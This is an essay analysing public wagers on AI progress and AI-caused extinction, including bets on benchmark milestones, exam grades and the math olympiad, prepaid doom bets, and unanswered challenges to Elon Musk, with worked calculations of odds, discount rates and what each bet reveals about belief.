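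AI systems had clearly reached one milestone by 1 January 2026, the olympiad gold medal, which came in July 2025. Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the bet if a second had also been reached. MATH is the most likely candidate, because a system that can solve most of an olympiad paper should have little trouble with 90% of MATH's mostly routine problems. However, a strict judge would have had to rule on whether test problems had leaked into the training data. In 2024 one reader posted what they considered significant evidence of leakage, but another was only partly persuaded. The remaining milestones depended on whether someone had published a result in the form the bet required.

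Barnett saw this problem. In a comment on the play-money Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that he would very likely lose unless something strange happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on his benchmarks. Traders gave him and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning in February 2025. After both men had paid, nobody had a reason to rule on the other six milestones. The short-timelines side very probably won on the original terms, but the bet ended with the concessions, without a judge's ruling.

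### Repeated short contracts

Barnett and Besiroglu had also offered to replace the long wait with a series of two-year contracts. Besiroglu had described the idea two weeks earlier in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), with five-year periods. It works like this:

1. Two people bet on a distant event at agreed odds.
2. At the end of the period, each privately tells an intermediary what probability they now give the event, and the intermediary announces both numbers at once.
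3. Either person can then end the bet. They settle according to how far the average of the two numbers has moved from the odds they agreed.
4. If neither ends it, the bet runs for another period.

Besiroglu gave no figures, but suppose two people stake $500 each on whether an event will happen, at a break-even probability of 50%. Two years later, the backer reports a probability of 70% and the other reports 40%. The average is 55%, five points above break-even, so the backer collects 5% of the combined $1,000, or $50.

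Under the terms described so far, the backer could collect more by reporting 100%. Besiroglu's remedy was to make both people accept further bets at whatever probability they report, with stakes large enough to make a false report costly. A reader asked whether they would have to accept either side of these bets, and he agreed that they would. The psychologist's procedure that Gillies describes protects against dishonesty in the same way.

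Another reader doubted that the two would ever agree, since each thinks the other is weighing the evidence badly and neither has to correct their view while the claim can't be tested. This reader preferred to bet on nearer events about which the two disagreed.

A subtler objection was that one bettor could owe the other money even if neither had learned anything. Suppose the backer privately believes 90% and the opponent 45%, and neither ever changes their mind. They agree on 50%, report honestly two years later, and average 67.5%. The backer collects $175 although nothing has happened. Besiroglu replied that someone who gets favorable odds has higher expected returns in any bet. That is true, but in an ordinary bet, whether they are paid depends on the event. Under his procedure, a payment is evidence of what the two people believe, and only indirectly of which of them is right. The reader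 who raised the problem suggested betting on how a busy prediction market or a Metaculus forecast would move, since neither bettor could easily control that.

The published terms of Barnett and Besiroglu's two bets do not mention the procedure. Barnett's concession after eleven months had much the same effect, except that he paid in full.

### Caplan's midterms

Barnett was on the other side in his next bet. In January 2023, Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labor economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, recalls being surprised that this failed to impress him, since ten years earlier programs could barely produce a coherent answer. Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies promised far too much and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. The two men agreed terms, which Caplan published in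 *AI Bet!*:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. It can take each exam only once.
- Caplan will grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if at least five of the six get an A or A−, and loses $500 otherwise.
- Barnett pays his $500 in January 2023.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept. That person can replace the exam with an earlier one. If they exclude more than four, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back.
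- If death or incapacity prevents either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

This is a prepaid bet, in which one side hands over money at the start and gets more back if it wins. Caplan did not have to worry about whether Barnett would pay, but Barnett had to wait for any winnings and risk Caplan not paying. The terms imply that if Barnett wins, he gets back his own $500 as well as Caplan's. At 7% a year, $500 would grow to about $750 in six years, so Barnett would need about a 75% chance of receiving the $1,000 to break even, compared with 50% if both men paid at the end. Caplan wrote that the terms already allowed for expected inflation, but he did not show how.

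Caplan would also grade the exams himself, and he stood to gain $500 by failing them. The right of appeal to Tabarrok reduced this problem. Tabarrok was hardly biased toward Caplan, since he had recently told him that AI could already beat most of their students. But Tabarrok could only exclude an exam, not raise its grade.

Two months later a reader gave the same exam to GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan awarded it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett had run the test separately and given GPT-4 66. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the answers were different, but Caplan's $500 stake doesn't appear to have biased his grading. He suspected that his blog post about the first test had ended up in GPT-4's training data, so he tried a midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm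 and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports a score of 74 out of 90, the highest in the class.

Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an equal mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an equal mix means a 50% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, the chance of at least five As in six is 7/64, or 11%. After GPT-4's first A, he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, which corresponds to an AI with roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam. In a few months, his implied estimate of Barnett's chance had risen from about 11% to between 85% and 90%.

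"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote, but he did not concede. He told The Guardian that it was "a reasonable forecast" that he would lose. The interviewer said that an AI had already met the terms, although Caplan's two posts covered only two exams. He does not appear to have formally conceded since, and a Manifold market on the bet was still open in February 2025, with his chance of winning at 7%. He has a reason to wait, because he already holds Barnett's money and, as he pointed out, inflation reduces the real value of what he would have to repay. Refusing to concede is therefore weak evidence that a bettor who has been prepaid still expects to win.

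Several of Caplan's readers doubted that exams were a good proxy. One argued that passing them has no economic value except to students who want to cheat, and would have preferred a bet on marketing copy or film scripts. Caplan changed his mind about what the software could do, but he still expected AI to take decades to have its full effect when he later made a growth bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. He explained this view in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

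In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an AI image generator could draw scenes exactly as described, such as a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms. It had to get at least three of five scenes right, with ten attempts at each. After three months Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Readers protested, and a team of professional evaluators accepted only one of the five scenes, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the farmer didn't look much like a farmer. They accepted two when they tested newer models in January 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, ChatGPT 4o got all five right in 2025, and Gwern, the agreed judge, ruled that Alexander had won. Alexander's premature claim shows why a bettor shouldn't judge a close call. His win also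 doesn't vindicate his original forecast that these problems would disappear after a few months of research, because he needed most of the three years the bet gave him.

### Gold at the olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on the dangers of advanced AI, have long disagreed about whether AI will become powerful gradually or suddenly. In November 2021 they looked for an earlier event on which their forecasts might differ, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold under contest conditions at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, having been built before that contest. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano took as 16%.

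They were betting reputation, not money. The natural measure of how much each should gain or lose is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it:

- If an AI wins gold: 16% / 8% = 2, in Yudkowsky's favor.
- If no AI wins gold: 92% / 84% = 1.095, in Christiano's favor.

An onlooker who thought the two men equally likely to be the better forecaster should therefore give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being the better one after a gold medal, or Christiano a 52% chance after four contests without one. Christiano expressed this in bits, which count how many times the odds double. Yudkowsky would gain one bit from a gold medal, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit if none came.

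A bet can produce these ratios exactly. Suppose each man has $1,000 and they bet at a break-even probability of 12%, halfway between their estimates. Yudkowsky stakes $45.45 and Christiano stakes $333.33. If there is a gold medal, Yudkowsky ends up with $1,333.33 and Christiano with $666.67, a ratio of 2. If there isn't, Christiano ends up with $1,045.45 and Yudkowsky with $954.55, a ratio of 1.095. A reader of Christiano's post worked through a similar example with slightly different odds.

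Other people bet real money on the same question. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar, who asked how winning such bets could lead people to change their minds.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* with detailed rules for when he would concede. The system had to work within the 4.5 hours that contestants get each day, and partly correct solutions earned no credit. A company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would generally accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

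The rules also dealt with an ambiguity about the date. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano would have given a 10% chance of success if companies had until December to try the 2025 problems. The likelihood ratio for a success would then have been 1.6 instead of 2, so the ambiguity could have reduced Yudkowsky's credit by about a third.

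In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six IMO problems perfectly within the time limit, scoring 35 of 42 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators graded it by the same criteria as the students' work. Google's systems had reached silver a year earlier, but they had needed two to three days and experts to translate the problems into formal language. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, notes that OpenAI had announced an identical score two days before Google, for the same five problems. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor.

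Both systems failed the sixth problem. Christiano had separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, at one of the contests, so the 2025 results gave Yudkowsky no further credit on that forecast.

### How little one result teaches

Even a likelihood ratio of 2 may overstate what the gold medal showed about the two men. Christiano had first suggested that someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. A reader thought about 1.05 times as much was more reasonable, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote and agreed it would be reasonable not to update much. He had never worked in automated theorem proving and said he was mostly testing an intuition about it.

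The choice of question also matters. Christiano later pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which he disagreed with Christiano most, which made it more likely than most to be one of Christiano's mistakes. Yudkowsky had first named several things that he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends, but the two could not agree on a test of any of them that would resolve in time. Anyone who saw only the olympiad bet would be judging them on the one disagreement that happened to be easy to settle.

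The usual remedy is to make more forecasts, but forecasters who differ this little need a surprising number of them. Suppose the right probability for every such question is 16%. Yudkowsky then gains one bit on Christiano 16% of the time and loses 0.13 bits the other 84%, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. An onlooker would typically need almost 90 independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in his favor. If 8% is right, it would take about 105 to reach the same odds for Christiano. Forecasters who disagree more sharply need far fewer questions. Had Yudkowsky said 80% to Christiano's 8%, the gold medal alone would have given a ratio of 10. Yudkowsky did not publish a number higher than 16%, though Christiano had invited him to do so if he wanted more credit.

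An onlooker can learn more about AI than about the forecasters from the same result. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, so he was treating the medal as at least as strong evidence about the future of AI as about Yudkowsky's judgment. He said he would update less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

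Likelihood ratios also explain how Barnett could lose his bet and keep fairly long timelines. Losing is strong evidence for short timelines only if it would have been unlikely under long ones. His concession therefore didn't require him to expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, as one reader told him it did. If reaching two milestones by 2026 were 95% likely under short timelines and 60% likely under long ones, the ratio would be about 1.6, enough to raise a 30% belief in short timelines to 40%. Over two years, Barnett's median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047.

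## Bets on the end of the world

The olympiad bet stood in for a disagreement that is much harder to bet on. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. Suppose he staked $100 on human extinction by 2030 against $10,000 of Caplan's. He would lose $100 if humanity survived, and if it didn't, nobody would be left to pay him. Better odds wouldn't help, because he could win only if he were dead and had no use for the money. Even someone certain of extinction should refuse such a bet, so a refusal doesn't show what they believe.

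### Paying the pessimist first

A prepaid bet, like the one on Caplan's midterms, avoids the problem as long as the optimist pays first. In a post for Econlib (2012), the economist Garett Jones called this "uninsurance", since the pessimist collects the premium at once and pays out only if things turn out fine. He suggested that for each $1 received, the pessimist should promise $2 in twelve years if they could put up collateral, and maybe $4 if they couldn't. Those terms are equivalent to annual interest rates of 5.9% and 12.2%. The difference is roughly what Jones thought an optimist should charge for the risk that the pessimist won't pay.

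Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan published the terms, which Yudkowsky had written:

1. Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 before 1 February 2017. (He sent it by PayPal.)
2. If nonaligned AI, meaning AI that humans don't control, has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for consumer price inflation since the bet began.
3. If it has, Yudkowsky owes nothing.

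If either man dies, the bet passes to his heirs, although Yudkowsky's main heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so almost any survivor would have to agree that he won. He would win even if an AI had started a war that killed most of humanity. He would also win if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world, though he couldn't collect. Caplan said he would happily have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could never collect if it happened.

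### A loan at 5.5% a year

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to pay off a mortgage after the end of the world either. Financially, it was almost the same as an unsecured loan. Yudkowsky received $100 and promised to repay twice as much in real terms after thirteen years, which is a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Caplan likewise called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because above that rate he could have doubled his money without betting.

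The pessimist's break-even probability therefore depends on what the use of $100 for thirteen years is worth. Let d be the pessimist's yearly real discount rate, the return above inflation that would make them indifferent between money now and money a year later. Let T be the number of years and p the probability of doom. The pessimist receives $100 now and has a 1 − p chance of owing $200 later, so the bet breaks even when

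100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + d)ᵀ

p = 1 − (1 + d)ᵀ / 2

The table gives the result for thirteen years, the length of Yudkowsky's bet, and for about 3.7 years, the length of two later bets that also double the money.

| Real discount rate | Break-even probability of doom, 13 years | Break-even probability of doom, 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | none needed | 29% |
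| 20% | none needed | 2% |

If Yudkowsky's discount rate is zero, accepting the bet implies that he saw at least a 50% chance that the world would end by 2030. If his rate is 5%, it implies a chance of at least only 6%. Observers don't know his discount rate, so they can't tell which bound applies.

A person who needs cash might accept the bet without expecting doom. If their only alternative is a $100 loan at 10% above inflation, they would owe $345 in real terms after thirteen years, so they should prefer to owe Caplan $200 even if they are sure the world will survive. A firm believer in doom who can borrow $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation should decline the bet. They would owe the bank about $129 if the world survived, which is $71 less than they would owe Caplan, and in practice they would owe nothing either way if it ended. The bank loan is therefore the better choice whatever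 probability they give to doom.

Raising the repayment would make an acceptance more informative. For a pessimist with a discount rate of 5%, a repayment of $377 instead of $200 would put the break-even probability at 50%. But a larger repayment would also make a bank loan look even better by comparison, so a refusal would be even less informative.

Hanson had pointed out this problem ten years earlier. In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed that one person pay another an ounce of gold a year until 2020, and then receive two ounces a year until 2030 if gold still had any value. Hanson answered that such bets would just reproduce interest rates. Those rates, he said, combine people's preference for having things sooner with their doubts about whether anyone will have to pay, and the two are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky eventually agreed, and wrote in *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong discussion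 of Jones's post, that he should simply have admitted the mistake.

### Why Yudkowsky made the bet

Yudkowsky explained under Caplan's announcement that the bet had begun as a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, that the program AlphaGo would not win its Go match against Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan had won every bet he had made. Yudkowsky decided to exploit both patterns by getting Caplan to bet that the world would survive. The terms also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed.

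Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view, though he thought people might infer something from the fact that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. That remark is better evidence of his timelines than the $100. Caplan's motives were more conventional. He found the worry fanciful, wanted to "advance our knowledge", and expected a good return.

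Yudkowsky's side of the bet would have been very cheap for an insincere pessimist. Someone who privately thought doom impossible and had a discount rate of 5% would value the future $200 at about $106 today. They would lose about $6 in exchange for a widely read blog post about their cause.

A reader of the same post described a stranger but more informative bet. He said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. If we ignore the delay, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought the chance of that outcome was below 1%. With a 25-year delay and a 5% discount rate, the limit would be 3.4%. Someone who thought nobody would ever build a superintelligence could also accept these terms, but Yudkowsky expected one, so for him the bet mostly concerned whether humanity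 would survive it. That is much closer to his actual claim than a bet with a 2030 deadline, although $10 is a very small sum.

### Colbourn's bets with Grilo and Caplan

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made larger bets at a much higher rate of interest. He thought AGI was zero to five years away and that it had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities, put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, describes the terms they agreed:

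- Grilo gives €10,000 to PauseAI.
- If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024.
- The money goes to Grilo or an organization he chooses. He was leaning toward The Humane League, which campaigns for better treatment of farmed animals.

On 21 April 2026, Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, a post on his blog Bet On It, that he had made a bet with Colbourn on the same terms he had given Yudkowsky. He had paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

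| | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn | Caplan and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment at the start | $100 in January 2017 | €10,000 in 2024 | $250 in April 2026 |
| Who received it | Yudkowsky | PauseAI | Colbourn |
| Repayment before inflation | $200 | €20,000 | $500 |
| Deadline for doom | 1 January 2030 | End of 2027 | 1 January 2030 |
| Time to repayment | 13 years | 3.67 years | 3.7 years |
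| Yearly rate above inflation | 5.5% | 21% | 21% |

Caplan was pleased to be doubling his money in less than four years instead of nearly thirteen. He argued that a pessimist should nevertheless be even more confident in 2026 that Caplan would lose, since AI had advanced much faster than most people expected.

Grilo wanted to raise more money for animals. He had previously given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports work on AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better use of the money. His investments had a long-run return of about 5% a year above inflation, so €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 over the period. The bet was therefore worth making if he expected to receive at least 60% of the €20,000, and he expected to receive 90%.

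The formula for the pessimist's break-even probability, when used with the optimist's discount rate, also gives the largest chance of not being repaid that the optimist can accept. For Grilo this was 40%. That figure includes the risks of extinction, default and forgetfulness, so his acceptance alone sets only a loose upper limit on the probability he gave to extinction.

Colbourn took the bet partly because he thought PauseAI could do far more good with a given sum in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that doom would prevent him from having to pay. Grilo calculated that at 50%, Colbourn would neither gain nor lose on average (€10,000 − 50% × €20,000 = 0). This ignores the delay before Colbourn would have to pay. With a discount rate of 5%, his average gain would be about €1,600.

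Colbourn also expected his investments, which included cryptocurrency and start-ups, to more than double in value if the world survived. If he was right, the bet would make him money even with no chance of doom, because he could keep €10,000 invested that he would otherwise have sold to make the donation. An observer who took this forecast at face value couldn't infer any minimum probability of doom from the bet.

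His main motive, however, was to show how serious he was by staking his own money, and he wanted people who dismissed the risk to do the same. He would have preferred to bet with "enemies, not friends", ideally an effective accelerationist (someone who wants AI development to go faster), because a bet with another member of the effective altruism movement attracts less notice. He would also have been more comfortable with a five-year bet, but he accepted the end of 2027 to get the first large bet of this kind made. The deadline is therefore a poor guide to his timelines.

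### Loans, publicity and sincerity

Zach Stein-Perlman argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that no beliefs could make the bet rational for Colbourn, because he could instead have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about 15,000 in four years, even at a high interest rate, or donated 10,000 of his own. If Colbourn couldn't afford that, Stein-Perlman added, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn could pay in 2028.

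Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he risked losing the collateral. Even so, these rates were lower than the bet's, which was 21% above inflation. Grilo defended the bet better by arguing that someone who can get cheap loans should take them until further borrowing costs as much as the bet, and then do both. This is right for someone who wants as much money as possible before the world ends. It also implies that a believer who refuses to bet may still have cheaper credit available.

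Colbourn's bets are still much better evidence of sincerity than Yudkowsky's. At a discount rate of 5%, someone who thought doom impossible would lose about $167 in today's money on Caplan's 2026 terms and about €6,700 on Grilo's. If they also placed no value on PauseAI's work, they would lose about €16,700 on Grilo's terms, because they would owe the repayment without getting anything they wanted.

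Another forum member thought it slightly harmful to present a bet one expects to lose money on as a statement of belief when its real purpose is publicity. The commenter cited a more extreme example, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which he conceded in 2023. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, but the objection has some force even if he was sincere. A campaigner may rationally pay several thousand euros to promote a cause he believes in, and the payment shows his commitment but not whether he puts the chance of doom by 2028 at 20% or 60%.

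Critics complained that the stakes of the smaller bets were trivial. One of Caplan's readers mocked the idea of signaling sincerity about the most important issues of the day with sums that hardly affected either man's income. Colbourn agreed that a small bet wouldn't have had the same effect. He had publicly offered to take up to $250,000 and said he would sell a rental house if necessary to repay it. In the spring of 2024, he said the offer had attracted one taker in nearly a year, for about $30. Several forum members became interested once Grilo's bet was public, including Marcus Abramovitch, who later bet against an AI crash and was willing to go to six figures. But it was hard to guarantee that Colbourn would repay the larger sums.

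### Whether the pessimist will pay

In a prepaid bet on the end of the world, Bob, who doesn't expect it, pays Alice, who does, and she repays him if she is wrong. The usual objection, made by a commenter in *Betting on bad futures*, is that Alice will spend everything she has by the date she predicts and be unable to repay him. Bob knows this, so he has reason not to pay her in the first place.

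Collateral protects Bob but removes Alice's reason to bet. Suppose she receives $10,000 and locks up $20,000 in escrow to guarantee repayment. Until the deadline, she has $10,000 less to spend than if she had not bet, and if she is right, she never gets the $20,000 back. If she wants to fund a campaign against AI, she would do better to donate $10,000 of the $20,000 directly and keep the rest.

Colbourn replied that his position differed from Alice's. He gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years, so he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway. He could use that money as collateral at little cost, provided it stayed invested while it was locked up. The objection is therefore much weaker against someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% than against someone who is nearly certain of it.

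The practical obstacles were harder to deal with. Colbourn considered using the house as collateral, but was told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Escrow would require a trusted third party and tie up his investments. An automated contract on a cryptocurrency network would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices crashed. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake. But he accepted that he couldn't expect strangers to take his word for it.

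Counterparty risk in these bets also depends on the belief in dispute. One of Caplan's readers noted in 2017 that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was related to his devotion to the cause, and would need reassessing as the risks became clearer. A forum member called Sasha argued that if Colbourn still expected doom in January 2028, he might think €20,000 would do more good in a campaign to prevent it than in Grilo's hands, and that a damaged reputation hardly mattered with so little time left. Colbourn found this attitude repugnant. He said he would not break his word even if he put the chance of doom at 90%, because he blamed the whole danger on people who damage a common good for short-term gain. Grilo thought Colbourn's altruism made him more likely to pay, and expected him to be no more worried in 2028 than in 2024.

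A reader of a later discussion suggested giving the pessimist a year after the deadline to earn the money. The pessimist could then spend freely beforehand, but the optimist would benefit only if the pessimist could still earn enough and chose to pay. In March 2025 Colbourn and another donor tried a more formal arrangement. The donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, as long as more than a billion people were alive on each date. They made it a conditional gift, hoping it would be easier to enforce than a wager. The rate is again about 21% a year above inflation. Splitting the repayment also gives the donor some warning if Colbourn cannot or will not pay the rest.

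These legal arrangements would cost more than the stakes of the $100 bet. Another of Caplan's readers thought the most important question was whether the two men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

### Whether believers should borrow and spend

Caplan uses the loan comparison against the pessimists. He writes that they would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years if they took their own view seriously, but that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

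Whether that follows depends on how confident they are. Suppose someone will earn $50,000 before 2030 and $50,000 in an equally long period afterward, can borrow without interest, and gets the same benefit from every doubling of spending. If they are sure the world will survive, they should spend $50,000 in each period. If they see a 50% chance of doom at the end of the first period, they should borrow about $16,700 and spend a third more than usual. At 90%, they should borrow about $40,900, which would leave $9,100 for the second period if the world survives. Interest would make these loans smaller. Caplan's argument is reasonable against people who claim near certainty of doom within a few years, but someone at 50% should take only a modest loan, which outsiders might never notice.

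Many believers also have little use for extra money. Someone whose main aim is to prevent the disaster gains from a loan only if money can reduce the risk. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argued that a prepaid bet on extinction gives the pessimist a brief and mostly useless period to spend the money. This objection seems too strong for the 2017 bet, since thirteen years is long enough to make use of $100, but it applies better to bets with close deadlines.

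Such a bet also affects the two sides' reputations unequally. Caplan can add a win to his record if humanity survives, but nobody will be around to credit Yudkowsky if it doesn't. Caplan's wins on these bets should count for very little, because anyone able to check the result will find that the optimist won, however large the risk was. This gives a pessimist who cares about their standing after 2030 another reason to refuse.

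### Betting on outcomes that people can survive

Lermen proposed betting on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a federal AI safety law, an agreement between the United States and China on the most advanced AI, or a moratorium on new data centers. A believer would back the policy at long odds. If it passed, they would win money and expect to live long enough to use it. If it failed, they would lose money they were less likely to live to spend.

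For example, suppose a believer gives a moratorium a 10% chance, and thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with one and a 40% chance without. Someone offers to pay them $600 if it passes in return for a stake of $100. Ordinarily this is a bad bet, with an average loss of $90 − $60 = $30. But if money is worthless to them in every outcome where humanity dies, only two outcomes count:

- The moratorium passes and humanity survives: 10% × 80% = 8%, and they gain $600.
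- The moratorium fails and humanity survives: 90% × 40% = 36%, and they lose $100.

Weighted this way, the bet is worth $48 − $36 = $12 to them, so they should accept it even though they give the moratorium only a 10% chance, below the 14.3% needed to break even.

The bet can therefore be profitable for both sides without prepayment, and the stakes can sit in escrow. But it reveals very little about belief in doom. A lobbyist who gives the moratorium a 20% chance, and has never worried about extinction, would accept the same offer. An observer who assumed that all the bettors valued money equally in every outcome would also overestimate how likely they thought the policy was. (Market prices on human extinction are hard to interpret for a similar reason.)

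Readers raised other difficulties. Someone who wants to spend the winnings on preventing doom might find money most useful when good policies narrowly pass or fail, and much less useful once an excellent policy has solved the problem, so it isn't obvious which side they should take. A large bet on a moratorium also gives the people betting against it a financial reason to block it. Finally, a person who doubts that AGI is coming may have no opinion about data center policy, so the two sides of the original dispute may not be on opposite sides of the bet.

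Another option is a prepaid bet on an AI milestone that would come before any catastrophe. In 2025 a forum member offered to take $50,000 from Grilo and pay back about $75,000 if AI couldn't do the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. He chose a milestone he expected to arrive while people could still intervene. He calculated the repayment by adding 4.5% interest a year for the loan, then a further 20% for the odds. If 4.5% was the right interest rate, he would break even if AI had a 16.7% chance (1 − 1/1.2) of reaching the milestone by 2031. Grilo declined because $50,000 was a large part of his savings, and because he too expected AI to have automated most software engineering by then, though he doubted that this would make the economy grow explosively.

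## Gary Marcus against Miles Brundage, and the challenges nobody accepted

Grilo explained why he declined, but many people ignore public challenges. Elon Musk is the best-known example. At the end of May 2022 he tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. The next day Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Marcus has since made him two larger offers, and Musk doesn't appear to have answered any of the three. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms imply that Brundage was very confident, but they reveal almost nothing about how confident Marcus was.

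### Three offers to Elon Musk

Marcus thought "AGI" was too vague to bet on. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he listed five things that he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and accurately explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
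- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology and innovation, matched the $100,000, and within days other experts had brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets, alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Two years later Marcus added that a single system had to do all three tasks.

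In Dialogue Review's *My $100,000 bet for Elon Musk*, Wadhwa describes the offer as even money, so the break-even probability was 50%. Someone who thought AGI "most likely" by 2029 and accepted the five criteria should have expected to profit. By Kaufman's formula, the delay and the fee on Long Bets would have raised the break-even probability to about 63%.

Marcus tried again in April 2024, after Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably exist by around the end of 2025. He recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising it to $10 million. A few days later, in *superhuman agi is not nigh*, Marcus admitted that he would have refused the bet in Musk's place. Musk's claim covered all intellectual work, so Marcus could have won by finding one thing that the best humans could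 do and AI could not.

On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, as Raj (2026) reports in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*. Two days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he had offered another $1 million bet and again got no reply. He accused Musk of repeating the 2024 forecast with the date pushed back two years.

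### What Musk's silence shows

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches. The Next Web (2022) called Musk "the world's richest blusterer".

But Musk had good reasons to ignore the offer even if he was sincere. For someone with $200 billion, losing $500,000 is like losing 25 cents for someone with $100,000. A reply would also have publicized his critic. Wadhwa and Marcus report that Marcus's post had close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours, without help from Musk. Attention is a common motive for such challenges. The essayist Freddie deBoer, who proposed a wager to Scott Alexander in February 2026, explained in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that he saw no other way to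 get people to take skepticism about AI seriously.

When people already expect a forecaster to ignore a bet, his silence is only weak evidence that he doesn't believe his forecast. In 2024 one of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market on whether Musk would take the $1 million bet. It gave a 93% chance that he wouldn't, and Marcus agreed. Suppose an onlooker accepted that figure and thought there was a 50% chance that Musk didn't believe his own forecast. Musk's silence could then raise the 50% to no more than 50/93, or 54%, even if an insincere Musk was certain to stay silent.

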